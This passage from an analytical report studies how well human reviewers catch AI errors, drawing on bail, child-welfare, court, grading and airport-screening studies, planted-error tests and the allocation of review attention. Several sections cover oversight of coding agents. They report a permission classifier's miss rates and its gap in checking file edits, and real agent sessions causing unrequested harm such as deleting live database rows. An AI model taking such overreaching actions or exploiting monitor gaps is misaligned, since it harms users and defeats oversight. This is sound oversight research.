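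The overall figures support the same conclusion. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved, more than the 14.7% expected if everyone had been released. This implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released, so judges on average detained people who posed less risk than those they let go. The 9% is a rough estimate, since an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. Releasing everyone would still produce more misconduct in total, about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, because more people would be free to commit it.

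The method relies on the straight line being a good guide and on judges pursuing the goal the law gives them. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the figure was 91%. The method cannot show whether any particular override was right. It also cannot show how the judges would have done without the algorithm, since all of them saw its recommendation.

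### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Only a background in law enforcement did, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. With 62 judges and several characteristics to test, that result could be partly luck.

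The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had noted. After hearing the case of a different defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in outcomes. In a survey about setting monetary bail, the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

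Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Their better group was also fairly broad, since it included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

Judges who performed well in the first half of their cases tended to perform well in the second. The researchers scored each half separately and found a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. A court could therefore use past results to help decide whose overrides to trust, but the judges' CVs and override rates would be of little help.

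### Call workers and a faulty risk score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced more encouraging evidence. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that showed them a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child would later enter care or be the subject of another report. For the riskiest cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often a zero where the records showed something else, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

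De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They therefore overrode the mark only modestly more often when it was wrong (43%) than they did overall (34%).

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory mark about equally often whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. But below the highest scores, their decisions showed no such clear pattern for cases that the tool had scored too high.

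A wrong score here means a miscalculated one, and even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. The researchers therefore also looked at whether social workers opened a case after an investigation. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened cases for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. This supports the call workers' choices, but the decision to open a case is another official's judgement, and the agency makes it only for families it has investigated.

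### Why both findings can hold

The call workers could check what the tool had got wrong because they had heard the call and the county's data system still held the correct family history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The bail algorithm had no comparable fault, so judges had to predict people's behaviour better than it did. Most of their extra information came from a short written report.

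The call workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong. Someone who forms an opinion of a family from the records and gives the score only some weight will depart from the score more often when it is wrong. Access to independent evidence therefore matters more than suspicion of the tool.

The two studies also set different tests. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers departed from the score more often when it was wrong, a test that workers can pass with only some discrimination. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges chose better than the algorithm alone. Reviewer B in the earlier example had some discrimination and still reduced accuracy. The call workers might also have done worse than a correctly working tool, but De-Arteaga and colleagues did not make that comparison.

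An organisation may therefore have good reason to keep reviewers who are slightly less accurate than the AI when it works normally, if they limit the damage when it malfunctions. How much accuracy is worth giving up for this protection depends on how often the AI malfunctions and how much harm results. But reviewers can limit the damage only if their evidence does not come from the same faulty system.

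### Randomising whether the judge sees the advice

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the algorithm's recommendation, so nobody could tell whether it had helped them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find out. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined whether the judge received a risk assessment and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant without it. Defendants did not know whether the judge had received this information, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

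The researchers count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone without cash bail who then misbehaves, and demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. They can observe the first kind but not the second. Randomisation still lets them calculate how the advice changes the number of both. Suppose the results look like this:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
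|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, no misconduct | 600 | 620 |
| Released without cash bail, misconduct | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |

Nobody knows how many of the people in the bottom row needed cash bail. But because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. With advice, the judge released 20 more of these people, so 20 fewer must have faced cash bail unnecessarily. The judge also released 10 fewer people who misbehaved. The advice therefore prevented 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases, although the total number of mistakes is still unknown. If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the evaluator can give it more weight.

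This design cannot produce a catch rate or an override precision, because both require the missing outcomes. It also cannot give an exact score for the algorithm alone. When the judge demanded cash bail from someone the algorithm would have released, nobody saw what that person would have done without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore only calculate upper and lower limits for the difference between the algorithm and the judge, and these are narrow when such cases are rare. The design also assumes that advice in one case does not affect decisions in others. If a judge learned from the risk assessments and applied the lesson to cases without them, the advice would look less useful than it was.

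In interim results from 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge's decision differed from the AI recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see it and about 25% when the judge did. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. Following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. The data favoured the judge for anyone who considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. Below those values, the data did not show whether the judge or the AI was preferable.

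These results may differ from the finding that bail judges do worse than an algorithm because the formulas were different and Ben-Michael and colleagues did not hold the release rate constant. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in 37% of the cases that the judge decided without advice, while the judge demanded it in 25%. The formula may rank defendants by risk quite well and make more mistakes only because its threshold, which the county could change, is too strict. Angelova and colleagues designed their comparison to remove such differences in strictness.

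### Debt cases, where the answer is in the file

Decisions about legal paperwork are easier to score than predictions, because an evaluator with enough time can find the right answer in the documents. When a creditor sues over a debt and the defendant does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a ruling made without hearing the other side. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends up to 30,000 such requests a year to its staff for review. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements.

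*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three trained law students independently checked each case, each taking about 14 minutes, and their majority view on each requirement became the ground truth. The audit found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the audit covered, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The court's reviewers had used no AI, so these figures show how much a hurried human check can miss by itself.

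The researchers then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students, chosen at random, also saw an AI assistant's recommendations on whether each requirement was satisfied, with quotes from the passages it relied on. Students with the assistant were right 94% of the time, averaged over seven requirements, compared with 88% for students without it. Those with the assistant were also 26% faster.

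Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. One requirement concerns the balance of the debt when the original lender wrote it off. Students' rejections on this ground were right 30% of the time without the assistant and 57% with it. The share of real defects they found rose less, from 79% to 86%, and there were only 14 such defects.

These figures show that the AI helped the students, but it is less clear whether the students improved on the AI. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Adding a student raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that this gain was more than chance. They report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Catching more than half of a 7% error rate would alone have added over three points, so the students must have lost more than two by rejecting correct recommendations. The students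 also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant had judged correctly.

Court staff know this work better than law students do, which might help them spot the assistant's mistakes. But they have less than half as much time per case and no explicit checklist like the one in the experiment, so they might accept the assistant's recommendations more readily. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

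### When acceptance is the only record

In many offices, the only evidence about an AI's findings is whether people accepted them. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that generates 15-second video advertisements from online product listings. AI models called judges inspect the videos and report faults, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. A reviewer then accepts or rejects each finding and adds any faults the judges missed.

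In a round of 120 advertisements, reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about products. The researchers also tested the product judge on 120 scenes from other advertisements, which people had labelled without seeing its output. Only 26 of the 56 scenes it flagged were defective, a precision of 0.46. The reviewers therefore seem to have approved many false findings.

That does not follow, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common defects are. The judge flagged 70% of scenes in the review round but only 47% of the blindly labelled ones, so a higher share of the round's scenes were probably defective. On the labelled scenes, it flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes and 30 of 91 clean ones. If those rates also held in the round, about 65% of its scenes were defective and about 84% of the flags were correct. Reviewers who accepted 75% of the flags would have rejected slightly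 too many.

Another comparison is more worrying. Two reviewers later examined 60 of the same advertisements with the AI's findings hidden. On average they marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes, whereas most reviewers in the original round had marked it as wrong in 58%. One of the two had also taken part in the original round and had marked 57% of the scenes with the findings visible. Two weeks later, with the findings hidden, this reviewer marked 19%.

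Fading attention explains part of that drop. With the findings hidden, this reviewer's rate fell from 25% over the first 20 advertisements to 12% over the last 20, and the reviewer also spent less time on each review. But the 25% was already well below the 61% for those same first 20 advertisements when the findings were visible.

The AI's findings may have helped people to see real defects, or people may have marked defects because the AI reported them. The reviewers did reject 153 of the 187 flags about pronunciation. But nobody had labelled the scenes in the review round without seeing the AI's findings, so Agarwaal and colleagues cannot tell how much of the increase was help and how much was over-reliance. To find out, a company would need people who have not seen the findings to label a sample of the same items. They would need enough time and care to find subtle defects, because any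 they missed would make correct AI findings look false.

### Wrong marks from a colleague or an algorithm

Reviewers who accept an AI's mistake might have accepted the same mistake from a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this possibility in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers made the suggested mark wrong on purpose and attributed it at random to a colleague or an algorithm. In some versions four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. In the others only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient.

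The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair one. A teacher who accepted the suggestion would be 3 points away. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points away if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. Teachers therefore corrected unfairly low marks less when they thought an algorithm had given them.

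When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The estimate was imprecise, ranging from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark under the AI label to 0.41 points further away. This range includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, the researchers report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed both together, which is another reason to score the two directions of error separately.

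The reason for the difference is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh marks stand because they considered the algorithm competent and responsible. But the teachers rated these qualities only after grading, and they generally rated the algorithm's ability below that of a human colleague. The effect appeared stronger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that these groups differ from other teachers.

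Each teacher marked a single exercise and could easily work out the fair mark from the list of correct answers. The experiment is therefore a good test of the label's effect but a poor guide to how many mistakes teachers would catch in ordinary grading, where they have to judge the answers themselves. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so teachers' own views of what the student deserved may explain some of the gap between their marks and the fair mark. Those views cannot explain the difference between the labels, because each teacher was randomly assigned a label.

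## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch by planting known ones

Goulas and colleagues introduced the wrong marks themselves, so they could measure how well teachers corrected them. An organisation can test its reviewers similarly by hiding known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers override.

Without planted errors, an evaluator has to wait for real ones, which a good AI seldom makes. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a week from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time sees about two errors a week. The evaluator also has to find the errors that the reviewer missed. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, only about one approval in 200 is wrong, so the evaluator has to recheck about 200 approved cases to find each miss. The evaluator already knows where a planted error is and what the reviewer should have done about it.

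Some regulators require such tests. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, give two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners see, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. The researchers propose similar tests for people who review AI agents' work at leading AI companies, and report that nobody has yet published one.

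### Building a planted-error test

Planted errors should resemble the ones the AI makes, but realistic errors are hard to create. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI systems that review research. The first batch was far too easy, so Litvak made harder errors by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main outcome. Together, the systems still missed seven of the final 100 errors, all of them omissions. A test that planted only false statements would not have revealed this weakness, and it could miss the same weakness in a human reviewer.

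The AI's own past mistakes are probably the best source of errors to plant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests of a classifier that now replaces permission prompts. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 harmful actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. The two sets contained different kinds of harm, so realism may not explain the whole gap. Still, an evaluator who had used only the artificial set would have greatly underestimated how often the classifier missed real harmful actions.

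Someone also has to check that each planted error really is an error. If two of 20 are acceptable on a fair reading, a perfect reviewer will score 90%.

Evaluators should record how serious each error is before the test begins, because afterwards they may be tempted to call the missed ones trivial. They should also report the results by severity. A reviewer who catches eight of ten minor errors and four of ten serious ones has the same overall catch rate, 60%, as one who catches four of the minor errors and eight of the serious ones.

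The test should randomize which cases carry a planted error and when those cases appear. If a supervisor plants errors only on Monday mornings, the test measures how well reviewers catch errors when they are rested. It is fair in most workplaces to tell reviewers that tests take place, but they should not know which cases are planted or what kind of error to expect. Even knowing that tests take place may make reviewers more careful, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted errors plausibly overstate real detection for this reason.

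Approving a planted error must do no harm. At airports, the system removes the false weapon and the screener inspects the bag again. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only the prompt's text was false, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. A hospital or court would need a reliable way to keep a planted error from taking effect after approval, and should check that it works before the first test.

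Where the error is planted determines what the test measures. An evaluator can put it directly in front of the reviewer, or put it into the AI's work and see whether anyone notices. Pistillo and colleagues recommend the second approach for AI companies, where automated monitors see the work first. Suppose the monitors flag 90% of flaws, people look at 20% of the flagged ones, and they recognise 80% of those they look at. The reviewers' catch rate is 80%, but the company catches only about 14% of the flaws (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8). The share of flagged work that people look at can be much smaller than 20%. Monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. Automated filters choose those 50, so a serious problem may have a much better chance of reaching a person than one in 2,000.

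### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 60%. The true rate, meaning the share the reviewer would catch over a very long series of similar errors, could be quite different. A standard formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 20, it runs from about 39% to 78%. (A more cautious method, the one behind the range given earlier for six catches out of ten, makes it 36% to 81%.) So the reviewer may miss most errors or catch more than three quarters. A perfect score of 20 out of 20 is still compatible with a true catch rate of 84%, which matters if the errors in question could kill someone.

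An organisation needs roughly 90 planted errors to narrow the interval to about 10 percentage points either side, and about 370 to narrow it to 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% after a training course, it needs about 350 planted errors before the course and another 350 after it.

The reviewer with 200 cases a week would take 45 weeks to see 90 planted errors at two a week. Planting eight a week would cut this to less than 12 weeks, but the reviewer would then see about ten errors a week instead of two, and people search differently when errors are common.

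An organisation can get a larger sample by pooling results across reviewers. Twenty reviewers who each see five planted errors provide 100 results, enough for a useful estimate of the team's catch rate. However, the formula treats each catch as independent. If a few reviewers are much better than the rest, their results cluster and the true interval is wider than the formula gives. The organisation also learns almost nothing about any one reviewer from pooled results.

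### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's experiment, in which 910 of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command, was a planted-error test. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and the command appeared partway through each session. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Anthropic ran its classifier on the same commands. The published counts are enough to fill in a complete table:

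| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. With so many testers, the 95% interval for the human figure is about 12% to 16%, so chance explains little of the difference.

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6% for both combined. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If this pattern holds elsewhere, people and classifiers tend to miss the same commands, so their combined catch rate can't be calculated as if their misses were independent.

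The 13.6% may not apply to working programmers. They might catch more errors than the testers, who had no project of their own at stake. They might also catch fewer, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were plainly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules in advance about when an agent had to ask for permission. Under these rules, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond what it should have done, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. The 148 exclude every action that participants refused, so the 90% approved is not a miss rate. The study still shows people approving unwanted actions in a different setting, and no vendor of coding agents designed it to promote its product.

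Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic's post doesn't specify what determined when the planted prompt appeared. If the timing was random, the early and late groups were alike, and something about the long run of prompts caused the drop. If the timing depended on how a session went, the late group might contain more people who click quickly, since they reach 50 prompts sooner. The post also doesn't give the size of each group. With 100 testers in the late group, the confidence interval around 5% would be 2% to 11%, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the difference unless the group was very small.

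Each tester received only one planted command, so the experiment cannot show how reliably any individual catches errors. A tester's catch rate is 100% if they refused the command and 0% if they approved it. Some of the 143 may have been careful throughout, and others may have happened to look up at the right moment.

Anthropic has an interest in promoting its classifier. That does not make its counts wrong, but a classifier's score depends heavily on what the tester plants. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that the classifier missed far more than the 17% Anthropic had reported earlier, particularly because it did not check file edits. Anthropic conceded in an earlier post that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment did not test careful people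 or subtle dangers, so it supports only the conclusion that the classifier beat hurried people at spotting obvious dangers.

Data from real use support part of the company's case. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do not simply accept whatever the agent proposes. But the two rates are hard to compare, because people may reject a plan after changing their minds about what they want, and plans are probably unsatisfactory far more often than single commands are dangerous. Planting flaws in both plans and prompts would show whether people review plans better.

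Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions under the classifier. These sessions came from real projects, but users chose which mode to work in and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. An AI model also did the grading. The planted test is stronger on both points because every tester faced a dangerous command and the right answer was clear.

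### What false override rates would add

Anthropic reported how often testers refused dangerous commands but not how often they refused harmless ones. Without the second figure, readers cannot tell whether the testers were bad at recognising danger or just very reluctant to refuse.

Estimates of the testers' discrimination (d′) and threshold depend heavily on how often they refused harmless commands. If they refused 13.6% of them, the same share as for dangerous commands, d′ was 0 and they were refusing at random. If they refused 3%, the overall refusal rate in real use, d′ was about 0.8. If they refused 0.4%, d′ was about 1.6, meaning they could spot danger fairly well but had a very high threshold for refusing. In that last case, persuading testers to refuse more readily would help, because they could catch half of the dangerous commands while refusing about 6% of the harmless ones. If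 testers were refusing at random, the same advice would only produce more interruptions.

The classifier's published false override rate is 0.4%, from Anthropic's earlier tests on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 89% of those. Out of 10,000 commands, it would block about nine dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, a precision of 18%. That is more than enough when a wrong block leads only to one retry, because the break-even precision is then very low.

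Litvak's benchmark has the same gap. The best system found 71 of the planted errors and made 512 comments, while the worst found 30 and made 125. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right, so the best system may have been better at detecting errors or may just have commented more. Evaluators can close this gap by planting cases they know to be correct and counting how often reviewers override them. Some of these cases should look suspicious, since almost anyone can correctly approve a routine one.

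### False weapons on airport X-rays

Airports have far more experience of planting errors than any organisation that uses AI. Their method, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was not, colleagues search the bag or test it for explosives.

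In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these false threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They first asked how many each screener needed to see before the scores could separate good screeners from poor ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. A common minimum is 0.7, or 0.8 if the score affects someone's job.

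In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, multiplying the number of images by k changes a reliability of r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so doubling the images to 186 raises 0.7 to 0.82. Across the whole four years, reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 214 images on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. An organisation that disciplines a reviewer based on their results on 20 planted errors therefore has far too little evidence, unless its reviewers differ from one another much more than airport screeners do.

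The test became less informative as scores rose. By the last six months, screeners were catching so many of the images that their scores bunched near the top, and it took 189 images to reach 0.7. More than half of the screeners had not seen that many. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise images they had seen before. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. A company that reuses a small set of planted errors can expect the same problem.

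Screeners' scores on false threat images predicted their success with real objects. The airport sent people through security with prohibited items, and screeners detected the items in 79% of 1,184 tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the false images had nearly one and a half times the odds of passing one of these tests. But screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real objects. Stored images can have odd edges or impossible positions, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that an artificial appearance may undermine the method. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is therefore better for comparing reviewers, or the same reviewers over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through.

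The airport study could not measure false alarms either. The system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and they rejected many for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

### Why planting too often changes the result

Screeners rarely see a real bomb, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe and colleagues established this in an experiment where participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too.

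*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed to be much more suspicious before reporting one. The standardised difference was 1.8, which is very large for psychology. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in how suspicious people needed to be, possibly because some weak results were never published, so the true effect could be smaller.

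A change in threshold alone can have a large effect on the catch rate. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 0 catches 84% of errors and wrongly overrides 16% of correct outputs. If the same reviewer comes to expect fewer errors and the threshold rises to 1, the catch rate falls to 50% and the false override rate to 2%. This may be the right adjustment to rarer errors, but an evaluator who plants many errors may measure a catch rate of 84% when the reviewer catches only 50% in ordinary work. The decline among Anthropic's testers may have a similar cause, since someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands has learned to expect another, whether or not they are tired.

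Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting changes performance on the real cases. In one experiment, students searched displays of letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers mixed 50 planted displays, all containing a target, among 150 ordinary ones. Detection in the ordinary displays rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Most of the gain was for the letter that appeared in four fifths of the planted displays, whose detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter did not reliably improve. In an earlier experiment, detection of a letter that the researchers never planted did not improve at all.

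Eye tracking suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most. By analogy, a company that plants only file-deleting commands may train its programmers to look for deletions, and may learn nothing about whether they would notice a data leak. Letters on a screen are much simpler than code or legal documents, so the size of the effect could be quite different in the workplace.

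The two lines of research disagree about false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found a shift in threshold, which should raise false alarms along with detection, but false alarms in Becker's experiments stayed below about 2% and did not increase. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that planting improved the search itself, although their task produced so few false alarms that a small increase would have been hard to see. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, and it raised false alarms as well. An organisation that starts planting errors should therefore monitor its reviewers' overrides of correct outputs.

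Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling people after every case whether they were right made them even less willing to report rare targets, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted cases, which made targets seem more common, and accuracy improved. Airports do something similar, but Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image.

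The change in behaviour distorts the measurement if the organisation later stops planting errors. After a two-week audit, for example, the measured catch rate will overstate how many errors reviewers catch during the rest of the year. If the organisation plants errors permanently, as airports do, heightened alertness is part of the reviewers' normal working conditions and probably a benefit. Planting errors at a low rate across many reviewers reduces the distortion. An organisation could also vary the rate at random between teams and see whether teams with more planted errors catch a larger share of them.

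### The first error and the ones after it

One planted error can change how people respond to the next. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. Pilots missed 32% of these events on average. They missed 50% when the event was outside the window and was the first or only one in the experiment, but 23% when an earlier event had already surprised them.

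Part of this gap arises because studies of first events more often used a display that shows the flight path as a tunnel in the sky and draws pilots' eyes into the cockpit. With that display, pilots missed 55% of first events outside the window, compared with 33% without it. Pilots missed 41% of events inside the cockpit, whether or not an earlier one had occurred. The studies also took place in simulators, where pilots may expect trouble more than they do on an ordinary flight.

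Evaluators can allow for this by reporting each reviewer's first planted error separately from later ones. Anthropic's design can't score individuals, but it suits this purpose well because each tester saw only one planted command. The testers were in a similar position to a programmer who has approved an agent's commands for months without meeting a dangerous one. Airport scores, by contrast, come from screeners who have already seen hundreds of false weapons and know that another will appear soon.

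## Attention allocation: whether scrutiny goes to the decisions that matter most

Most reviewers have more decisions than they can check carefully, so the harm they prevent depends partly on which ones they choose. Reviewers who look where the AI is most likely to be wrong can spend most of their time on minor errors. For example, a coding agent may often pick a clumsy variable name but very rarely delete a database.

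### The value of reviewing a decision

The value of review is the expected loss that checking a decision prevents. Let e be the chance that the AI is wrong, M the loss if the error stands and k the chance that review fixes it. Checking can also do harm, so let f be the chance that the reviewer overrides an output that was correct, and F the cost of doing so. Then

value of review = e × M × k − (1 − e) × f × F.

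The result can be negative, as it is for Reviewer B, who lowered accuracy from 90% to 86%. It is −0.04 per case if both kinds of mistake count as one unit of loss. The term k matters as much as the others. A benefits officer can't discover an undeclared job by rereading the application, so rereading has little value even if many applicants leave out a job.

Some decisions take longer to check than others. Reviewers therefore prevent the most loss by ranking cases by the value of review per minute and checking the highest first, unless the last case doesn't fit into the time left.

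Suppose a reviewer has 200 minutes for 1,000 cases, fixes half the errors in the cases they check, and never overrides a correct output.

| Cases | Error chance | Loss per error | Minutes each | Value of review | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 error-prone | 20% | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 20 high-stakes | 2% | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 880 routine | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With 200 minutes available, the best plan starts with the 20 high-stakes cases. Checking them takes 100 minutes and prevents 10 units of loss. Spending the other 100 minutes on 50 error-prone cases prevents 5 more, for a total of 15. A reviewer who ranks cases only by their chance of error spends all 200 minutes on error-prone cases and prevents 10 units. Checking every case would take 1,180 minutes and prevent 24.4 units, so a reviewer who takes cases in random order gets through about 17% of the work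 in 200 minutes and prevents about 4 units.

### Allocation efficiency

Allocation efficiency is the loss a reviewer's choice of cases is expected to prevent, divided by the loss the best plan would prevent in the same time. It is 1 for the best plan, 0.67 for the ranking by chance of error and 0.28 for random order.

Evaluators can calculate a real reviewer's efficiency from a record of the cases they checked. Someone who spent the 200 minutes on 10 high-stakes cases, 40 error-prone ones and 70 routine ones would prevent 5 + 4 + 0.35 units of expected loss, for an efficiency of 0.62. This measures only the choice of cases. The calculation uses the same chance of a fix for the reviewer as for the best plan, so a careless reviewer can still score 1. A score of 1 also doesn't mean that the reviewer had enough time. In this example, the expected loss without review is 48.8 units, and even the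 best plan prevents less than a third of it.

Estimating the inputs is the hard part. Past audits can supply error rates for each type of case, but the loss from an error is usually a judgement, so evaluators should test how far that estimate can change before the ranking does. Here the high-stakes cases come first as long as an error in one of them causes a loss of more than 25 units. If the true loss were 10 units, reviewing those cases first would prevent 7 units of loss, less than ranking cases by their chance of error would prevent.

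For people supervising robots and other automated systems, *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) recommends comparing how operators divide their attention with the optimal strategy. Because the optimal strategy may be impossible to know, Pina and colleagues suggest approximating it by computation, or using the strategy of experts or of the best performer. Using the best performer's strategy is risky for AI review, because every reviewer may neglect the same cases. They also suggest measuring how long a machine stays in a poor state because its operator hasn't noticed. For someone who supervises several AI agents, that would be the time between an agent going wrong and the person looking at it.

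*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) shows how people can misallocate attention even with a clear goal. Sixteen people each directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that collected objects from a maze. They had eight minutes and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight. Participants with eight could have left two idle, but only three did. The others tended to send in too many and then spent the last minute trying to get them out.

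The researchers then built a model of the task to compute which robot the operator should attend to at each moment, and tested ways of giving operators its advice. They concluded that such a model should be used to guide operators, not to control them, because small changes in the situation can make its predictions wrong. The same caution applies to allocation efficiency. A score of 0.3 deserves an explanation, but a reviewer who scores 0.9 may know something about the cases that the estimates leave out.

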